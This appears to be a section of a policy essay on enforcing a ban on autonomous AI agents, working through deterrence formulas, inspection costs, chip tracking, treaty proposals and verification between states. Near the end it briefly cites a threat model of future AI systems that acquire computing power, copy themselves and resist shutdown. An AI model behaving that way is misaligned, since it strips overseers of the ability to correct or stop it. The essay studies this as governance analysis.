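Most would-be evaders will obey a ban on agents if they expect to lose money by breaking it. Four quantities decide whether they do. G is the private gain from running an agent for a year, c is the yearly cost of hiding it, p is the chance that the authorities catch the evader within the year, and F is the penalty. The evader spends c in any case, keeps G if nobody notices, and otherwise loses G and pays F. On average, evasion earns

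(1 − p) × G − c − p × F

Evasion pays if this is above zero. To deter it, the authorities need a detection probability of at least

p = (G − c) / (G + F)

Suppose hiding an agent costs $2 million a year and the penalty is $30 million. A firm that would gain $10 million, about as much as the office firm with 300,000 tasks, obeys the law if its chance of being caught is at least 20 percent. That chance must be about 75 percent for a gain of $100 million and about 86 percent for a gain of $200 million.

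To turn these percentages into a budget, suppose agents could run at 10,000 sites, an inspection costs $50,000, and an inspector who visits a site with an agent finds it 80 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, since no country has had to enforce such a ban.

| Yearly gain | Detection needed | Inspections a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 2,500 | $125 million |
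| $100 million | 75% | about 9,400 | about $470 million |
| $200 million | 86% | about 13,800 | about $690 million |

Inspecting every site once would catch only 80 percent of agents, which is not enough to deter the evader with $200 million to gain. Inspectors would have to return to about 3,800 of the sites. The $690 million figure also depends on a second visit having an independent 80 percent chance of success. If the first inspector missed the agent because it looks just like a legal service, the second will probably miss it too.

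Improving inspections can cost less than adding more. If inspectors found 95 percent of agents instead of 80 percent, they could deter the same evader by visiting about 91 percent of the sites once, for roughly $450 million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about audits of organizations that hold personal data. An auditor who checks 8 of an organization's 20 safeguards, and notices 80 percent of the faults in those 8, has a 32 percent chance of finding any given fault. Three yearly audits raise that chance to 69 percent, but automated checks and a better choice of what to examine can raise it sooner.

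None of these budgets is large for a government, since even $690 million is only about 0.002 percent of US output. But they assume that inspectors have a list of all 10,000 sites, which is harder to meet than the cost. If half the sites where agents could run are missing from the list, inspectors who visit every listed site once will catch only 40 percent of evaders, too few to deter an evader with $100 million to gain.

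The formula also holds only if the authorities can take back the year's gain. If evaders could keep it, deterring the $10 million firm would require a 27 percent chance of detection instead of 20 percent. Even certain detection would not deter the $100 million evader, who would keep most of the gain after paying the $30 million fine. Authorities can easily confiscate money in a company's account, but it is much harder to take back the gain from a discovery that the evader has already sold or published.

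### Why larger fines eventually stop helping

A government can save on inspections by raising the penalty. If the penalty were $300 million instead of $30 million, a 25 percent chance of detection would deter the evader with $100 million to gain. But this only works if the evader can pay. Someone who owns $50 million loses the same amount whether the fine is $50 million or $5 billion, so deterring them requires at least a 65 percent chance of detection.

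The standard result is that, under certain conditions, the best fine equals everything the offender owns, because a fine that high lets the government spend as little as possible on detection (Polinsky and Shavell 1991). Their paper, *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, shows that when some offenders are richer than others, the best fine is generally lower than the wealth of the richest, and may be lower than most people's wealth.

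A lone operator with little wealth can be nearly as hard to deter as a large company, because a fine can't take more than the operator has. The freelancer in the earlier example gained $136,000 a year from an agent. Suppose this person owns $50,000 and spends $10,000 a year on secrecy. Even if the fine takes everything, the authorities need a 68 percent chance of detecting the violation to deter it, almost as high as for the firm with $100 million to gain. There could also be far more freelancers than large firms.

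Prison can deter people who have little to lose financially. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) treat the form of the penalty as a separate choice from its size. If the freelancer dreads a prison sentence as much as losing $1 million, an 11 percent chance of detection is enough to deter them. But a sentence can only be so long, and prison does not deter someone who is out of reach in another country.

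A government can also cut violators off from advanced chips, which can hurt a firm more than a fine. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests allowing only companies and countries that submit to oversight to acquire large numbers of these chips. The threat is credible because few companies can supply them. Many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. In a services world, a firm cut off from AI would have to pay people $400 a task while its rivals charged $64, and it would probably have to close. That is a severe penalty for a firm with a valuable lawful business, but it would hardly deter someone who set up a company only to run an agent.

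Very short research runs are the hardest to deter with penalties. A yearly inspection has about a 1 percent chance of catching an 88-hour run. At that rate, deterring even a run worth $10 million would take a penalty of $790 million, which few people or companies could pay.

### Finding a training run and finding an agent

The most detailed plan for enforcing a worldwide limit on AI is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, slightly less than some well-known models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need inspectors' approval.

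To enforce these limits, the treaty would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would reach the limit, and that many chips would have to run continuously for two years to complete a banned training run. Governments would register groups above 10,000 chips on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years.

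The treaty would not ban agents, and people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose this approach partly because controls on use would be more invasive than controls on training. The main reason, given in Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), is that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but anyone with a copy can then run it on a few.

The difference in cost is very large. The table uses the invented price of $50,000 a visit and estimates of the world's data centers cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

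| Activity to find | Chips needed | Places with enough power | Cost of visiting each one once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | 10,000 or more | 335 to 1,325 data centers | $17 million to $66 million |
| Running agents for a large firm | about 100 | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers | $500 million to $1.5 billion |
| Running one copy of a model | a few | millions of ordinary buildings | $50 billion for each million |

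Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, divide enforcement into three tasks. Governments have to stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules, make sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities, and find chips that are already hidden. They compare eight proposals and find that most attention has gone to monitored facilities. They conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

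Satellite images reveal most data centers with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller ones increasingly resemble ordinary commercial buildings. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Sales records help too. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. The office firm's agents need about 114 chips, so a million could supply nearly 9,000 such firms.

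Inspectors have to find the chips and also determine what they are doing. Training can be easy to recognize because, with 2025 methods, it needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data center with slow connections could run models but not train them. Agents and bounded services don't differ physically in this way. Barnett describes controlling how people use models either by looking for forbidden work or by checking that the chips run only approved models. Checking for approved models doesn't work against agents, because the same model can power both the legal service and the agent. Inspectors would again need records of who set and ended each task, which companies have good reasons to keep private.

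As a last resort, the authorities can shut down a monitored data center. That is acceptable for enforcing a limit on training, but shutting down many data centers would also cut off the lawful services that make a ban on agents tolerable.

### How tips can replace random inspections

Scher and colleagues' treaty allows "challenge inspections" of sites suspected of hiding chips, rather than relying on random visits. Each country could face at most 20 a year. The United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, and the country concerned would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

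If the inspectors chose 20 of 10,000 sites at random and detected evasion at 80 percent of the evading sites they inspected, they would have a 0.16 percent chance of catching a given evader. To reach the 20 percent chance needed to deter a $10 million gain, they would need intelligence that narrowed the search to 80 sites. To reach the 75 percent chance needed to deter a $100 million gain, they would have to narrow it to 21.

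Employees may be the best source of such intelligence. The treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. If four people at a firm know about its agent, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the firm has a 19 percent chance of being exposed that year, even without an inspection. That risk alone is nearly enough to deter a firm from seeking a $10 million gain. With ten people, the chance is 40 percent. The risk grows with the number of people who know, but a lone operator avoids it, as does a firm whose agents do most of the work that would otherwise require accomplices.

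### Why the requirement rises over time

Better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. The treaty uses an estimate of a threefold reduction a year, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. If a training run needs 10,000 chips today, a threefold yearly reduction would bring that down to 16 chips, the treaty's limit for unmonitored groups, in just under six years. A 60-fold reduction would take about 19 months. Once training needs so few chips, a ban on it would be as hard to enforce as a ban on use.

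To slow this down, the treaty would also restrict research on training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them through interviews. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, from searching for secret projects to monitoring declared laboratories, and roughly ranks them by cost and benefit. But Barnett warns that controls on human researchers would be much less effective if AI could do the research itself. In a services world, AI could legally do so unless the ban specifically prohibited using it for AI research.

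Power consumption is also becoming a less useful sign of large-scale computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing would need about a tenth of the electricity after five years.

Running a finished model may also require fewer chips over time. If the number needed for a given job fell tenfold in a year, the office firm's agents would need about 11 chips instead of 114, putting them below the treaty's limit. Even if the number fell only threefold each year, they would be below the limit in two years.

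Cheaper AI leaves the value gap largely unchanged but makes evasion harder to police. Suppose the cost of hiding an agent falls from $2 million to $200,000, and the number of sites where one could run rises from 10,000 to 100,000. The detection rate needed to deter a $10 million gain rises only from 20 to 24.5 percent, but the annual cost of inspections rises from $125 million to $1.5 billion because there are more sites to inspect.

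An evader also needs a capable model, and some models that anyone can download are not far behind the best. Scher and colleagues consider two of these, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, close to the state of the art in 2025. Someone who downloads a model does not have to steal it, pay for it or worry that its developer will notice how they use it.

Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because even the largest open models, at about one terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) finds that most plans for halting dangerous AI depend on keeping models secure and restricting open releases. It also urges governments to start tracking chips soon, because delay makes the task harder.

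### Better services as a form of enforcement

A government can also reduce the detection it needs by reducing G, the evader's gain. In the formula, the required detection rate falls from 20 percent to 9 percent when the gain falls from $10 million to $5 million. Below $2 million, no detection is needed because the agent no longer earns enough to cover the cost of hiding it. Better lawful alternatives to banned agents can reduce G without inspections.

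But not every improvement in AI has this effect. In the office example, a model that raised reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent would increase the agent's saving from $34 to $48.40 a task. The office firm would gain $14.5 million a year from evasion instead of $10.2 million, and the required detection rate would rise from 20 to 28 percent. Better models make it safer to skip the review, so they can increase the temptation to evade the ban even as they improve the legal service.

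Cheaper reviews have the opposite effect. If better tools cut the cost of a review from $50 to $20, the agent saves only $4 a task at 99 percent reliability. The firm's gain falls to $1.2 million, less than the cost of hiding the agent. A government that wants to keep agents out of ordinary business could therefore achieve more by funding faster and more reliable checking than by funding a large inspection force. Tools that help people write briefs quickly could also achieve more, as could rules that allow longer briefs for low-risk services, as long as the rules do not become so loose that they effectively permit agents.

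Controls on models could widen the advantage of legal services. Suppose governments stopped the release of new open models and kept the closed ones secure. Lawful firms could use each new model, while evaders would have only an old one. If the old model is 97 percent reliable, an unreviewed agent built on it costs $70 a task. A reviewed service using a 99 percent reliable model costs $64. Evasion would then cost $6 more per task than using the legal service, even if nobody enforced the ban on agents.

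That advantage would last only as long as the models stayed secure and legal AI kept improving. A treaty that froze training would end it, because evaders would soon have models as good as everyone else's. A services world with improving legal AI might therefore be easier to police in ordinary business, although the same progress would make any stolen model more dangerous.

This approach is weakest where the gain does not come from saving labor. Better office services do not reduce the value of a secret military agent or of being first to make a discovery.

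### Verification and retaliation between states

A government that breaks the ban will not penalize itself, so other countries have to impose F. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow measures beginning with trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. As a last resort, countries could sabotage or destroy the offender's AI hardware. The treaty states this openly because the threat deters only if everyone knows about it.

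A low chance of detection may be enough to keep states in an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rivals that both benefit from restraint but could each secretly move ahead. In its main example, the country that is behind has 12 months to discover cheating before it is too late. A 32 percent chance of exposure during those months, equivalent to an average of one discovery every 31 months, makes cheating no better than cooperating. The required chance is this low because a country that cheats risks losing the benefits of cooperation as well as facing retaliation.

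The same model also sets an upper limit on inspections. Countries dislike having foreign inspectors in their data centers, so a very thorough system may keep them from joining. An agreement is possible only if deterring cheating takes fewer inspections than would drive members away. This condition becomes harder to meet as AI development speeds up. If a secret lead became decisive in 3 months instead of 12, inspectors would have to detect cheating at four times the rate to deter it equally well.

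*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that formal enforcement of a ban on superintelligence may be largely unnecessary. If leaders understood how dangerous a race to build it would be, fear of war with a rival could be enough to stop them from racing. This depends on leaders agreeing about the danger, because a government that expects an agent to give it a decisive advantage, and thinks it can control the agent, has much less reason to hold back.

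Severe retaliation for a minor violation is also hard to believe. No country would bomb a data center because a rival's ministry used an agent for routine purchasing. Barnett notes that leaders may be unwilling to follow through even on serious threats, but expects that those worried enough to restrain their own AI would also be worried enough to enforce the limit. That seems right for agents that could threaten other countries. For agents that only make an economy somewhat richer, trade penalties are more believable, and the offender may decide that the gains outweigh them.

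Military sites are also difficult to inspect. The treaty would allow less intrusive methods there, such as automated monitoring instead of foreign inspectors with full access. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missiles are large enough for inspectors to count, while a military agent could run on a few chips in a building full of permitted AI.

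### Whether a ban can hold at all

Many people doubt that such an agreement could survive. In the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that each AI developer does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and finds it harder to control in eight respects. For example, AI is cheaper to start developing, its military and civilian uses are harder to separate, and compliance is harder to verify. As evidence that competition overrides restraint, Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years.

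The drone war is weak evidence about a ban with inspections, because neither side had agreed to limit its drones and nobody was checking. More importantly, under the deterrence formula, pressing ahead pays only when detection is too rare or the penalty too small, and governments can change both. Dasdan's pessimism is most convincing for agents that need only a few chips, where governments have the least power to change either, and least convincing for training runs in data centers that satellites can see.

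*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses the same objection through the question of which kind of agreement would give the smallest advantage to the first country to break it. On this view, a ban can succeed without eliminating evasion if it keeps evaders small, slow or unprofitable. Laws against tax fraud work this way, since some people still cheat, but not enough to bankrupt the state.

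For most agents in ordinary business, some undetected evasion does little harm. Suppose ten evaders will run agents whatever their chance of being caught, perhaps because they misjudge the risk or care about something other than money. If the annual chance of detection is 20 percent, an average of eight will escape each year. If those eight secretly use agents to handle purchasing, their rivals will lose some business, but little else will change.

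Enforcement that would deter a rational evader is not enough if a single agent could do enormous harm. Inspecting all 10,000 sites twice a year would cost $1 billion and catch 96 percent of evaders, but there would still be a 34 percent chance that at least one of ten evaders escaped. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the authorities would have to catch 99.9 percent. The same problem arises between states. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the level of detection that deters a rational government still lets a secret project succeed 68 percent of the time if the government goes ahead anyway. Limiting that risk to 10 percent would require a discovery rate six times as high.

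Keeping evaders small and slow gives some protection. A hidden laboratory with a hundredth of the usual computing power for experiments would take a long time to build a dangerous agent, which gives the authorities more chances to find it. The protection is much weaker if the evader starts with a model that is already dangerous. Barnett considers future systems that could acquire computing power, copy themselves to new machines and resist attempts to shut them down. If such a system were also capable of catastrophic harm, starting on a few chips would hardly limit it. The evader could cause that harm without intending to, and no fine could compensate for it.

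Governments could guard against that case only by keeping such models away from evaders or by preventing anyone from training them. Preventing training is more reliable, because governments would have to monitor hundreds of large data centers instead of millions of buildings, but lawful services would lose those models too. Nobody can yet tell exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so Barnett recommends acting early. In a services world, that would mean setting the limit low enough to rule out some harmless and valuable services along with the dangerous ones.
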